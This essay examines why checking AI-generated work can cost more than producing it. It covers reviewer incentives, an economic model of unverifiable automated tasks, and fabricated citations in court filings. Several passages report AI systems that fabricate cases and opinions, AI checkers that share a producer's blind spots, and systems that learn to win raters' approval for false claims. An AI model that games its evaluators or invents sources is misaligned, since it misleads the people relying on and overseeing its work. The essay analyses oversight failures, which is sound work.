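# When Checking AI Output Costs More Than Producing It

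## What it costs to produce work and what it costs to check it

In law, medicine, software and science, one person usually produces a piece of work and another checks it before anyone relies on it. A partner reads a junior lawyer's brief, and a programmer reviews a colleague's proposed change. These practices developed when writing took longer than checking. Large language models now produce a plausible draft in minutes, while a person may still need an hour or a day to find out whether it is right. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (Ma, 2026) points out that the effort of writing also spared reviewers some work, because it kept out people who were unwilling to make that effort.

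Generation cost is the time and money needed to produce one piece of work. Checking cost is the time and money needed to establish, to a stated standard, whether it is right. The cost ratio is checking cost divided by generation cost. When the ratio is above 1, checking the work costs more than producing it. The ratio rises whenever generation cost falls faster than checking cost, even if no check becomes harder. *Making Agent-Mediated Contributions Governable* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls this generation-verification asymmetry.

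Three more quantities describe the review. Review coverage is the share of output that someone examines before use. The detection rate is the share of errors in the examined work that the reviewer finds. The reviewer's stake is what the reviewer gains by finding an error or loses by missing it, which may be far less than what everyone else loses from the error.

To build *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of professional tasks, OpenAI collected experts' reports of how long 220 tasks took them and timed experts as they graded AI attempts at the same tasks. Doing a task took 404 minutes on average, worth $361 at median wages, and assessing an attempt took 109 minutes, or $86. If human work takes as long to assess as a model's, which OpenAI did not measure, the ratio of assessment time to production time was about 0.27 for the experts' work. GPT-5, OpenAI's 2025 model, was about 90 times faster than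 the experts, taking roughly four and a half minutes a task, so its ratio was near 24. Lijo (2026) calculates in *Counting the Bandages* that, on these figures, the time needed for assessment would limit the speedup to at most 3.6 times even if the model never made a mistake. GPT-5 did make mistakes, and the speedup was 1.12 times once an expert had reviewed each attempt and redone the failures.

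### The parts of a check

An estimate of the effort needed to check work means little unless you know the standard the work is checked against. "Is this right?" can mean at least four different questions, and some take much more effort to answer than others.

The easiest thing to check is whether a cited source exists. Annotators for *CiteAudit* (2026), a benchmark of real and invented references, searched scholarly databases, publishers' sites and Google Scholar for each reference, then compared its title, authors, venue and year with the record they found. This takes patience but little knowledge of the subject, and software can do much of it. The tool *RefVerifier* (Mocan, Angermeir and Kreitz, 2026) looks up each reference in three databases and flags contradictions.

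Checking whether a source supports the author's claim takes more work, because someone has to obtain the source, find the passage and judge it. RefVerifier could obtain the full text of only 57.6% of 992 references, and on eight manuscripts its verdicts agreed with a human annotator's 71% of the time. According to Mocan and colleagues, reviewers rarely do this check because they lack the time. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) pooled 46 studies of about 32,000 quotations and found that 16.9% were wrong, with 8.0% seriously misrepresenting the source. The rate has not changed since the 1980s, so even long before AI could generate papers, referees either seldom opened the sources or missed many errors when they did.

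Reviewers also have to reconstruct the reasoning. An author has the claims, evidence and assumptions in mind as a connected structure and flattens it into prose, and Ma argues that every new reviewer must rebuild that structure. *Ascertaining Learning* (2026), which concerns university mathematics, argues that overseeing takes less work than producing only when a bounded check exists. The extreme case is a proof written for a computer to check. No such check exists for deciding whether an exponential or a logistic curve suits a growth process, so overseeing that decision takes about the same competence as making it.

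Omissions are also hard to check for, because nothing on the page points to them. A doctor can find what an AI summary of a patient's chart left out only by reading the chart, which is most of the work of writing a summary. Omissions seem to be more common than inventions. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians gave 147 sets of comments on such summaries and reported missing information more often than invented information. In 2026 results that appear in *Should I and Can I Use AI for Forensic Psychiatry Report Writing?*, Grolleau and colleagues found inventions in 2 of 100 AI summaries and omissions in 25. None of the 46 studies that Baethge and Jergas pooled counted missing citations.

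Confirming that every citation exists is a real check that takes little effort, but a reviewer who does it may learn nothing about the argument. Two cost ratios are therefore comparable only if both checks meet the same standard.

### Four writers and one reviewer

Suppose a firm has four writers and one reviewer, all working eight-hour days. Each writer spends four hours on a draft and finishes two a day. The reviewer spends one hour on each draft, so she checks all eight in a day. The ratio of checking time to writing time is 0.25.

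Now the writers get an AI system, and each produces ten drafts a day, at 48 minutes apiece. Checking a draft still takes an hour, so the ratio of checking time to production time is 60/48, or 1.25. The reviewer can check only eight of the day's forty drafts, so review coverage drops to 20%.

Whether a reviewer is overloaded depends on both the cost ratio and the number of writers per reviewer, so nothing special happens when the ratio passes 1. Once the reviewer is working at full capacity, coverage equals 1 divided by the product of these two numbers. Here that is 1/(1.25 × 4), or 20%, and coverage began to fall as soon as the ratio passed 0.25. A firm with the same ratio of 1.25 but one writer per reviewer would still cover 80%.

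The reviewer could instead spend 12 minutes on each of the forty drafts. Whether that is wise depends on the kind of errors they contain. Lijo models checking as a search in which every further minute has the same chance of turning up an error not yet found. If an hour finds 80% of a draft's errors under that assumption, 12 minutes finds about 28%. Skimming all forty drafts then beats spending an hour on each of eight, which finds 80% of the errors in a fifth of the drafts, or 16% overall. The assumption probably suits invented citations better than faulty arguments. If the reviewer has to absorb a draft before spotting its errors, the early minutes turn up almost nothing. Under one slow-starting curve that Lijo also tried, 12 minutes would find about 6%.

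### When a check pays the reviewer

All this assumes that the reviewer checks whatever she has time for. Whether checking is in her interest is a separate matter.

Let p be the chance that a draft contains an error, d the detection rate, B the reviewer's stake and c the checking cost, which for now she bears herself. If she approves the draft unread, her expected loss is p × B. If she checks it, she pays c and still faces p × (1 − d) × B from the errors she misses. Checking is the better choice only if

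p × d × B > c.

*Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) applies the standard cost-loss model, which goes back to Murphy (1977), to AI answers. Under this model, an answer should be reviewed when its chance of a fault exceeds the cost of review divided by the loss a fault would cause. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) also accounts for errors that remain after review, as d does above.

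Suppose a draft has a 5% chance of containing an error (p), a check would catch the error 80% of the time (d), and the check costs $50 (c). If an error would cost the client $10,000, the check is worth 0.05 × 0.8 × $10,000 = $400 to the client, eight times its cost. But if the reviewer bears the cost of checking and only $500 of the loss, the check is worth $20 to her, and doing it leaves her $30 worse off. She may therefore skip it even if she is not lazy and does not trust the machine too much. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) gives the worker and the institution separate losses from a failure and shows that a perfectly rational, unbiased worker can check less than the institution would want.

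More accurate drafts widen the problem. If p falls to 1%, the figures are these:

| Chance of error | Worth of the check to the client | Worth to the reviewer | Stake at which a $50 check pays her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $400 | $20 | $1,250 |
| 1% | $80 | $4 | $6,250 |

The client still wants the check, but the reviewer has even less reason to do it, because she would now need five times the stake to make it worthwhile. At any error chance between 0.625% and 12.5%, checking is worthwhile for the client but not for her. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves a general version of this result. If a worker's pay rises linearly with measured accuracy, the expected pay needed to sustain a given level of effort grows at least in proportion to 1/p, where p is the chance of an error. More elaborate pay formulas slow that growth, but as long as pay depends only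 on accuracy, the expected pay still rises without limit as errors become rarer.

The detection rate may also fall as errors become rarer, because people who search for rare targets miss a larger share of them. In a simulated baggage-screening task described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, cutting the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% raised the miss rate fourfold. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites the same weakness in trained radiologists and airport screeners. These are visual searches, and we can only guess how much the effect applies to reading briefs or code. But even a weaker effect could remove the benefit of checking. If d fell from 80% to 50% as p fell to 1%, the check would be worth exactly $50 to the client, and nobody would gain from it.

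The rule above covers only whether to check, but real reviewers also choose how long to look. In Lijo's worked example, an error takes five minutes on average to find and ten to repair, but 600 minutes to deal with if it escapes. Checking therefore saves time overall when more than about 0.85% of drafts are faulty. If the checker bears only a twentieth of the 600 minutes, the same share as $500 of $10,000, checking saves the checker time only when more than 25% of drafts are faulty.

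### What happens to the drafts nobody reaches

The reviewer in the example leaves 32 drafts a day unread. These drafts can wait and still be checked later, but they form a backlog, which is work waiting for review because it arrives faster than anyone can check it. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) shows from queueing theory that waiting times then grow without bound. In the example, one five-day week adds 160 drafts to the backlog, which would take the reviewer twenty days to read.

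The reviewer can also sign the drafts without reading them. This is a form of nominal review, which is approval recorded without an examination that could have found the error. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026) treats nominal review as the natural end point when decisions arrive far faster than people can verify them. In its account, reviewers still approve decisions as a formality, but they rely on proxy signals and understand little of what they approve.

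The firm can also limit intake or add checking capacity. An intake limit restricts what people may submit for review, through a cap, a fee or a required test, for example. To add capacity, the firm can hire more reviewers (it would need five in all) or use a tool that cuts the check from an hour to 12 minutes. *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) finds uses for both remedies in a model of peer review, where submission fees deter weaker researchers from imitating stronger ones and better checking technology lets each referee review more in the same time. The paper also finds that capacity can shrink because referees volunteer fewer hours when they expect each hour of reviewing to establish less of scientific value.

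People often combine intake limits, nominal review and actual checking. *AI-Augmented Research* (Kuhle, 2026) models readers who are short of time. They ignore papers by authors with low reputations, trust papers by authors with high reputations and verify the ones in between. As the effort of writing a paper falls to zero, the number of papers they verify stays the same and its share of the total approaches zero. Ignoring papers by low-reputation authors works as a crude intake limit, while trusting papers by high-reputation authors without reading them is closer to nominal review.

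A review collapse is a large fall in review coverage or detection rate while approvals continue, so a backlog alone does not count as one. Better drafts do not necessarily prevent it. Before AI, the firm produced eight drafts a day, each with a 5% chance of an error, or 0.4 errors a day on average. The reviewer missed a fifth of them, so 0.08 a day got through. Forty drafts a day at 1% also contain 0.4 errors on average. If she reads eight and approves the rest unread, about 0.34 get through, four times as many as before, even though each draft is one-fifth as likely to contain an error. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) gives a milder example in which applications to a review agency triple and the agency's error rate halves, but harmful approvals still rise by half.

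### Two predictions

The volume of work may determine whether an overloaded reviewer lets the pile grow or signs without reading. Monperrus, a software researcher, holds that review works only when producer and checker move at similar speeds, and that a large mismatch ends in rubber-stamping. His rule is "never pair an infinite producer with a finite checker". Catalini, Hui and Wu, in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), take this idea to its limit, where the share of AI work that people can verify goes to zero. If they are right, review fails where checking costs the most relative to producing.

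The rival explanation is that review fails where the reviewer has the least at stake, whatever the ratio of checking costs to production costs. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School have studied how the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises as AI errors become rare. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* concludes that organisations that do not reward oversight either overpay for it or quietly lose it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) similarly argues that when the consequences of a missed software defect feel remote, shallow review is rational even for someone who means to be careful.

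The two causes can reinforce each other. An hour spent on one draft delays all the others, so a long queue raises the real cost of each check, c. In one case from Bartolucci and Vivo, risky drafts become more common and the queue more congested, and the error risk at which a check becomes worthwhile rises from about 11% to 33%. A large stake also has a limited effect, because even a motivated supervisor has limited time, as *Flow-by-Flow* emphasizes.

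Still, the predictions differ when the cost ratio and the stake point in opposite directions. Suppose an overloaded reviewer would face serious consequences for missing an error. If the cost ratio determines how she responds, she will keep approving work with little checking. If the stake does, she will let the backlog grow, insist on an intake limit or get help. Now suppose a reviewer has easy checks, plenty of time and nothing to lose. She should review the work well if the cost ratio determines her behavior, but do little more than sign off if the stake does.

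## An economic model that predicts unchecked AI work

A formal model lies behind the prediction that review fails where checking is expensive. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, the economists Christian Catalini, Xiang Hui and Jane Wu describe an economy as a long list of tasks. Each task has a cost to automate, which is what an AI agent costs to do it, and a cost to verify, which is what a person costs to establish that the result is right. The cost to automate equals the complexity of the task divided by the product of computing power and accumulated knowledge, so it falls as either of them grows. The cost to verify task i is

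w(S) × t(i) / S.

S is the checker's experience, and w(S) is the wage of someone with that much experience. The feedback delay, t(i), is the time before anyone can see whether the result was right. A compiler rejects broken code within milliseconds, while an investment in a start-up may take ten years to fail. The formula divides by experience because an experienced checker can often predict the outcome without waiting for it. More computing power does not reduce this cost unless it goes into tools for checking.

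The delay is an odd measure of effort. Two reports may each take a day to read, but if one proves right or wrong in a week and the other in ten years, the formula makes the second about 500 times as costly to verify. Catalini, Hui and Wu defend this by arguing that the checker remains answerable for the result throughout the delay. Their cost to verify therefore includes exposure to blame as well as the cost of checking.

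### Four zones of work

A firm automates a task when an agent costs less than a worker. It can afford to verify the result when verification costs less than its verification budget, the most it would pay for that assurance. These two tests sort all work into four zones. Suppose an economy has 100 tasks, split as in the last column:

| Zone | Cheap to automate | Affordable to verify | Everyday example | Tasks |
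|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe industrial | Yes | Yes | A spreadsheet formula, which you can try at once | 40 |
| Runaway risk | Yes | No | A retirement savings plan, whose flaws may take decades to show | 30 |
| Human artisan | No | Yes | Mending a tap, which either drips or doesn't | 10 |
| Pure tacit | No | No | Bringing up a child | 20 |

In this example, agents can cheaply do 70% of tasks and people can afford to verify 50%. Catalini, Hui and Wu call the 20-point difference the measurability gap. The verifiable share is the 40% of tasks that agents can cheaply do and people can afford to verify. The gap understates the danger because 30% of tasks are in the runaway risk zone, where agents can cheaply do the work but people can't afford to verify it. The economists accept that this zone is what matters. If computing became so cheap that agents could do every task, and nothing else changed,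 the safe zone would grow from 40% to 50% of tasks and the runaway zone from 30% to 50%.

The cost ratio does not decide which zone a task falls into. Suppose an AI system drafts a contract for $1 and a lawyer charges $500 to check it. A firm willing to pay up to $2,000 for verification will have the contract checked, even though checking costs 500 times as much as drafting. If the system writes a product description for $1 and a check costs $10, the ratio is only 10, but a shop willing to pay only $2 for verification will skip the check. The verification budget depends largely on what a mistake would cost the firm, so the model already includes a version of the stake explanation.

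### Who gains from skipping the check

Suppose an AI-written report saves a firm $300, and a $200 check would catch any error in it. The report has a 2% chance of containing an error that would do $15,000 of harm, so the expected harm without a check is $300. If the firm bears only a tenth of that harm and other people bear the rest, it gains $270 on average by skipping the check and $100 by doing it. The firm therefore has an incentive to skip the check, even though the expected gain for everyone combined is zero without it and $100 with it.

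Catalini, Hui and Wu call the harm that escapes in this way a "Trojan Horse" externality. An externality is a cost that falls on people outside a transaction. They calculate its size by multiplying the amount of AI work, the share that nobody verifies, and how far the work departs from what people wanted. One example is a codebase that passes every functional test but has a vulnerability deep in its dependencies. The firm records the gain immediately, but the harm may not appear for years.

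Competition can make this worse. A firm that verifies carefully produces tools and knowledge that its rivals can also use, but it pays the full cost itself. *Post-AGI Economies* (2026) adds the problem of hidden quality. If AI-made attestations make authentic and fraudulent work look alike, both sell at the same price, and a careful supplier has trouble recovering what it spent on checking.

Catalini, Hui and Wu therefore want commercial agents above a set level of autonomy to carry financial guarantees in proportion to the harm they could do, through mandatory liability insurance or capital requirements. They also want standard incident reports and auditable records, which insurers would need to price the risk, and public registries of outcomes and failures, funded by governments. They concede that private insurers may be unable to cover the systemic harms of the most capable systems. Catalini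 told MIT Sloan, his business school, that rules limiting AI to assisting people were unlikely to survive competition, so he would rather change incentives than slow development. In the example above, the firm would choose to pay for the $200 check once it bore more than two-thirds of the harm.

### Where the checkers come from

In the model, automation can also deplete the supply of good checkers. People gain experience through routine work and deliberate practice, and lose some of it every year. In the simplified version, experience settles at the share of time spent on both activities divided by the yearly rate of loss. If people spend 40% of their time on routine work and 10% on practice, and lose 10% of their experience a year, experience settles at 5. If AI then takes over three-quarters of the routine work, experience falls to 2, and each check costs two and a half times as much at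 unchanged wages.

Catalini, Hui and Wu call this the "Missing Junior Loop". They cite research by Brynjolfsson and colleagues that found a 16% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. That is evidence about hiring, and doesn't yet show whether the next generation will be worse at finding errors. Carl Benedikt Frey of the Oxford Internet Institute also warns, in Social Europe's *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution* (2026), that firms that hire and train fewer juniors will look leaner until a hidden error surfaces. Catalini, Hui and Wu propose replacing the lost work with simulated practice, which they compare to flight simulators.

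The prediction depends partly on how the model treats experience. Its equation counts routine work and practice but leaves out time spent checking, so in the model a junior lawyer who compared AI drafts with the case law all day would learn nothing. This seems strange, because the economists think that checking teaches the machine, since an expert's corrections become training data (they call this the "Codifier's Curse").

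The other assumption is that wages stay fixed. Elsewhere in the paper, Catalini, Hui and Wu let pay rise faster than experience, as it may for scarce experts. If someone with four times the experience earns eight times as much, her checks cost twice as much. By the same formula, a less experienced workforce would make checking cheaper. The argument could still hold if a shortage of experts pushed up their pay, but the paper does not model how wages would respond.

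### When AI does the checking

When human checks are expensive, a firm will be tempted to have one AI system check another. In the model, the cost of an AI check falls towards zero as computing power grows, so verifying every task eventually looks affordable. But if the checker and the producer have similar designs, they may share blind spots and make correlated errors. Catalini, Hui and Wu conclude that measured verification would rise while the work drifted further from what people wanted.

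An AI checker can raise or lower the number of hidden errors, depending on what it replaces. Suppose 50 of 1,000 drafts are faulty. A person who checks them all and finds 80% of the faults lets 10 faulty drafts through. An AI checker that misses 30 of the faulty drafts because it shares the producer's blind spots, and finds 80% of the other 20, lets 34 through, yet the firm can still report that it verified every draft. But if the person had time to check only a fifth of the drafts, she would find about 8 of the faulty ones and about 42 would get through. The AI checker would then be an improvement, unless the firm was so reassured by its verification figures that it released more work or dropped the human check.

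The model multiplies the drift by a penalty that the economists assume to be much larger than 1, without measuring how often AI systems share errors. The algebra is also incomplete, because drift is proportional to the measurability gap. If AI checking brought the measured gap down to zero, drift would be zero too, however large the penalty. To get their result, Catalini, Hui and Wu need drift to depend on the gap in reliable verification, which the equation does not separate from the measured gap.

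### What volume adds

The cost to verify is the same whether agents do a task ten times or ten million times, because the verifiable share counts kinds of task rather than pieces of output, as review coverage does. Catalini, Hui and Wu argue in one passage that AI work can grow without bound while human hours cannot, which would drive the verified share to zero. Their core equations give a milder result, in which tasks with quick enough feedback stay verifiable as long as people keep up some practice and so retain some experience.

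Hiroki Naito's *Flow-by-Flow* focuses on volume. Review is adequate only if the load, which is the number of submissions times the reviewing time each one needs, does not exceed the time available. Naito assumes that the load grows by a percentage each year, while hiring and training add a fixed amount of capacity. The load must therefore eventually exceed capacity, however much slack there is at the start. With 30% annual growth and no further hiring, doubling the number of reviewers postpones that point by only 2.6 years, and a permanent 95% cut in the load postpones it by 11.4 years.

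In Naito's example of the review agency, harmful approvals rise even though the error rate halves, because there are so many more applications. Suppose a drug agency wrongly approves 2% of 1,000 applications, or 20. If AI-assisted development triples the applications and better screening halves the error rate, the agency wrongly approves 30. To prevent any rise, the error rate would have to fall to a third of its old level. The extra applications may also bring more useful drugs, so more failures do not by themselves show that the public is worse off. Naito replies that where errors do severe or irreversible harm, what people will tolerate depends on the absolute number of failures.

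He also cites evidence that reviews get worse when reviewers have less time. When promotions cut the hours that patent examiners had for each application, the examiners searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were less valid on average. But the claim that overload is inevitable depends on capacity growing more slowly than the load. If both grew by the same percentage, a reviewer who started with spare capacity would still have some. Naito calls his capacity rule an uncalibrated hypothesis and limits it to fields where anyone can submit work and no mechanical check exists. The rule doesn't cover a hospital whose fixed staff use AI for diagnosis, because the hospital controls its caseload.

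### Is checking time fixed by biology?

MIT Sloan's press release about the model, *In tomorrow’s AI economy, what’s the role of humans?* (2026), describes the time a person takes to check AI work as "fixed by biology". That goes further than the model does. Biology limits how many hours a person can work, but how long a check takes also depends on the task and the tools. For example, an engineer can recalculate the load on a bridge today instead of waiting fifty years to see whether it stands. Catalini, Hui and Wu themselves show that monitoring tools can lower the cost to verify by shortening the feedback delay, and that practice can lower it by raising experience.

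Such shortcuts work better in some subjects than in others. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) contrasts mathematics, where a program such as Lean can check a formal proof almost perfectly, with software for an open and changing world. Users may have misstated what they need, and tests may omit important conditions, so an automatic check can pass a program that fails in use. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) argues that checkers which are sound, inexpensive to run and hard to game exist only in formal settings such as proofs, running programs and games. It excludes human raters because a system trained hard enough to please them learns to win approval for false claims. If that is right, giving the same raters more hours would not solve the problem.

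Making output easier to check can still move work into the safe zone. In Social Europe, Frey links a 14% productivity gain in customer support partly to standardised tasks, whose results people could evaluate more easily. Catalini, Hui and Wu would welcome such changes, but their definition of verification hides part of the benefit. Once a check is fully measurable, as a software test is, they count it as execution rather than verification. Only checks that need a person still count as verification, so some of the human bottleneck exists by definition.

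Sampling can lower the cost of checking much further. Catalini, Hui and Wu regard it as unavoidable once AI work outgrows the supply of experts, and say that additional work then lowers the verified share. But if a reviewer examines 300 documents drawn at random and finds no faults, she can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the whole batch are faulty, provided she would recognise a fault. This holds whether the batch contains 100,000 documents or a million, so the checking cost per document falls as volume grows. That may be enough for product descriptions, but it is not enough for prescriptions, because a batch of 100,000 could still contain nearly 1,000 faulty ones and the reviewer would not know which.

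### What the model derives and what it assumes

Some results follow from the equations. As computing power grows, agents become the cheaper option for every task, and the verifiable share can never exceed the share of tasks that people can afford to verify. But Catalini, Hui and Wu take the growth of computing power, the wage and the verification budget as given. They also assume that people do less routine work as agents become capable of more.

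More importantly for review collapse, in the core model an agent does the work wherever it is cheaper than a person, whether or not anyone can verify the result. The model leaves out firms that let drafts wait in a backlog or decline to use the agent. An extension lets firms choose how much to deploy and verify, and their verification budget shrinks to a minimum as liability disappears. This supports the claim that firms will be tempted to skip checks, though the economists leave the full formal treatment to a later version of the paper.

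The model also has no reviewer with interests of her own. It treats work as verified if the firm can afford a check, so it cannot represent cases where a reviewer checks the work in name only while her employer wants a real check and believes it is getting one.

Testing the model requires estimating the verification budget in advance. Otherwise, a defender can explain any unchecked work by saying that the check must have cost more than the budget. Insurance premiums, penalties and the review hours written into contracts could provide an independent estimate. The model would then look wrong if firms with little liability and expensive checks regularly held AI work back until someone had examined it. It would also look wrong if reviewers often signed work unread where checks were cheap and their employers stood to lose a great deal.

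Other observations would count against particular parts of the model. If people who learned their trade by reviewing AI work found planted errors as often as people who learned by drafting, that would undercut the argument about lost junior jobs. The warning about AI checkers would fail if independent audits found fewer escaped errors after firms replaced thorough human review with AI. And if, in work with slow feedback, checking costs fell as fast as generation costs without lowering the share of errors caught, there would be no reason to expect the runaway risk zone to grow.

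## Invented citations in court filings

A lawyer who cites an earlier decision in a brief is assuring the judge that the decision exists and supports her argument. Anyone can confirm that it exists in about a minute, so the effort required cannot fully explain why lawyers have repeatedly skipped this check since chatbots became widely available.

Most lawyers trace the problem to *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a case in a federal court in New York. Two lawyers opposing an airline's motion to dismiss an injury claim used ChatGPT for research because their legal database subscription gave them limited access to federal decisions. They cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the citations, the two stood by them and filed copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. Judge P. Kevin Castel fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000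 and made them write to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. He saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool, but held that existing rules make lawyers responsible for the accuracy of what they file.

### What a one-minute lookup can settle

The Free Law Project, a non-profit, runs a free page where anyone can paste in a citation and see the case it points to. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a version for programmers that compares every citation in a brief with a collection of more than 18 million and flags those it cannot match. Neither tool shows whether a real case supports the point it is cited for.

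Barago (2026), in *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two-Way Street*, gives the example of a brief that cites an opinion to show that an appeals court should defer to the trial judge, even though the court in that opinion decided the question afresh. A lookup would not reveal this error.

In the California Court of Appeal case *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), 21 of the 23 case quotations in the losing side's opening brief were fabricated. Most of the cases were real, so confirming that they existed would have exposed only a few of the problems. Searching the cases for a few of the quoted words would have exposed many of the others. For example, one quotation included the phrase "frivolous litigation tactics", and the judges noted that neither "frivolous" nor "tactics" appears anywhere in the case.

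No one seems to have published timings of these checks, so the table below uses guesses for how long each one takes. It assumes that a lawyer uses AI to draft a brief with 20 citations in half an hour.

| Check | Minutes per citation | Time for the brief | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the case exist? | 1 | 20 minutes | 0.7 |
| Does the quotation appear in it? | 5 | 1 hour 40 minutes | 3.3 |
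| Does it support the argument? | 30 | 10 hours | 20 |

If these guesses are even roughly right, looking up every case takes less time than producing the draft. A theory based on the ratio of checking time to production time would predict trouble with the ten-hour check, but not with the twenty-minute one.

Part of the explanation may be that the short check used to take no extra work. A lawyer writing a brief without AI had to find a case before she could cite it, so she knew it existed. With AI drafting, looking up the case becomes a separate task at the end, when the brief already looks finished.

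Errors that are harder to catch may now be becoming more common. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) cites a February opinion in which the Fifth Circuit federal appeals court observed that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or false statements of law. Software helps with these too, though less reliably. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* describes a test in which an AI agent caught every non-existent case but only 84% of misrepresented ones.

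### What the count of cases measures

Damien Charlotin, a lawyer and researcher who teaches at HEC Paris, began collecting court decisions about AI-invented material in April 2025. His database had 2,184 entries on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them from the United States. By 23 November the total was 2,334, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

An entry in Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* generally means that a court found or implied that someone relied on invented material. Charlotin leaves out mere allegations, with a few exceptions he calls judgment calls, and does not try to track every fake citation. Some entries record only a warning or an order to explain, so the total is not a count of punishments.

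It is also a poor guide to how often AI-assisted filings contain fakes. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* divides an earlier US count of about 955 by roughly 40 million cases filed since January 2023, and gets one documented incident per 41,000 cases. But most of those 40 million cases may not have involved AI, and the 955 leave out fakes that nobody caught. A useful rate would need the number of AI-assisted filings and the share of fakes that courts and opponents miss, and nobody knows either. Counts from different collections are also hard to compare because each has its own rules. The tracker in Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), for instance, reached 100 in October by including suspected cases as well as confirmed ones.

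Charlotin's quarterly figures have fallen during 2026, from 462 to 435 to 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter. He credits better AI models and tools for most of the decline, and he told Robert that, all things considered, there are not that many cases. The latest figures will probably rise, though, because the database still seems to be adding some older decisions. It grew by 150 entries in the six weeks after 10 October but shows only 117 for the whole fourth quarter so far.

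Most of the American entries involve people representing themselves. Vaquill (2026), a legal data company, downloaded the database in October and counted 885 such entries, compared with 587 involving lawyers. US entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

People who argue their own cases have a great deal at stake and can use the free lookup, but they may never have heard that chatbots invent cases. Even those who have heard probably lack the training to judge whether a real case supports their argument. Courts also treat these litigants unevenly. In Charlotin's early entries, an Australian court dismissed a man's appeal without penalising him for his fictitious authorities, while a court in Maine threw out a complaint and ordered the person who had filed it to pay the other side's costs. These litigants have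 no licence to practise that a court could threaten, so the rest of this section concerns lawyers.

### Mostly small firms

*Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) examines which lawyers were behind these filings. Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher, downloaded the US part of Charlotin's database on 9 October 2025 and excluded 160 cases of people representing themselves. After she removed a duplicate and two misclassified entries, 114 cases involving lawyers or paralegals remained, with orders dating from June 2023 to early October 2025. She read the orders, looked up the lawyers' employers where necessary, and recorded the size of each firm.

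The 114 cases involved 129 firms or government offices. Half (65) were lawyers practising alone and another 51 were firms of 2 to 25 lawyers, so small practices made up 90% of the total. Only two firms had more than 1,000 lawyers. The faulty filing came from the plaintiff's side in 56% of cases and the defendant's in 31%. The rest were bankruptcy, family and other matters that did not fit either label. The AI tool was identified in only 34 cases, 18 of which involved some version of ChatGPT.

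Pfefferkorn's study has no comparison group, so its 90% figure can't show that small firms check less. They may, since they often have no colleague to read a draft, and Pfefferkorn mentions heavy caseloads and limited support. But she also says that small and solo practices dominate the American profession. Without knowing what share of briefs they file, or how many of those they write with AI, we can't say how far 90% differs from what chance would produce. Large firms may also make the same mistakes and catch them before filing. Pfefferkorn had to guess in some cases whether a lawyer practised alone, and she left out entries about expert witnesses, which excluded some prominent cases.

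Large firms make these errors too. In April 2026 Sullivan & Cromwell, one of the best-known firms in New York, told a bankruptcy court that an emergency motion contained citation errors and that the firm's lawyers had not followed its policies on AI. The opposing firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, had pointed out the errors.

### What the signing lawyer stands to lose

Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who signs a filing certifies, after a reasonable inquiry in the circumstances, that its legal arguments have a proper basis. *Withers v. City of Aberdeen* (2026), a ruling of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi, explains that courts judge this by an objective standard at the moment of signing, so good faith does not protect a lawyer. One lawyer in that case pointed out that the fake decisions she cited had stated the law correctly, but the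 judge gave her no credit for it. In *Noland*, the California judges described a stricter duty, under which the responsible lawyer must personally read and verify every citation.

Penalties vary widely. Of the 587 US entries involving lawyers that Vaquill counted, 116 recorded a professional sanction and 158 had a dollar figure, with a median of $3,000. The dollar figures include both fines and awards of the other side's legal fees, so not all of them are punishments. The largest, $110,204.38, comes from *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a federal case in Oregon with orders in December 2025 and March 2026. The court found that deleting the fake cases while keeping the statements of law they had supported was not a correction, and called it a cover-up.

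In March 2026 the Sixth Circuit fined two Tennessee lawyers $15,000 each and ordered them to pay their opponents' full legal fees for the appeal, plus double costs. Their briefs contained more than two dozen fake or misrepresented citations, although LawNext's *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026) notes that the court did not expressly find that AI had produced them. In June the Ninth Circuit fined two immigration lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months. Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference* reports that the errors in their case had been defended as typos.

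Penalties of this size justify the twenty-minute lookup much more easily than the ten-hour reading. If the lookup costs a lawyer $100 of her time and a fake citation has a 50% chance of being discovered, a $3,000 fine alone makes the lookup worthwhile when more than about 7% of her drafts contain an invented case. If a suspension and lost clients raise the total loss to $50,000, the threshold falls to 0.4%. The ten-hour reading costs $3,000, so a $3,000 fine could never justify it, and a $50,000 loss would do so only if more than 12% of her drafts misrepresented a case. Wanting to win is a better reason for lawyers to read carefully than avoiding penalties.

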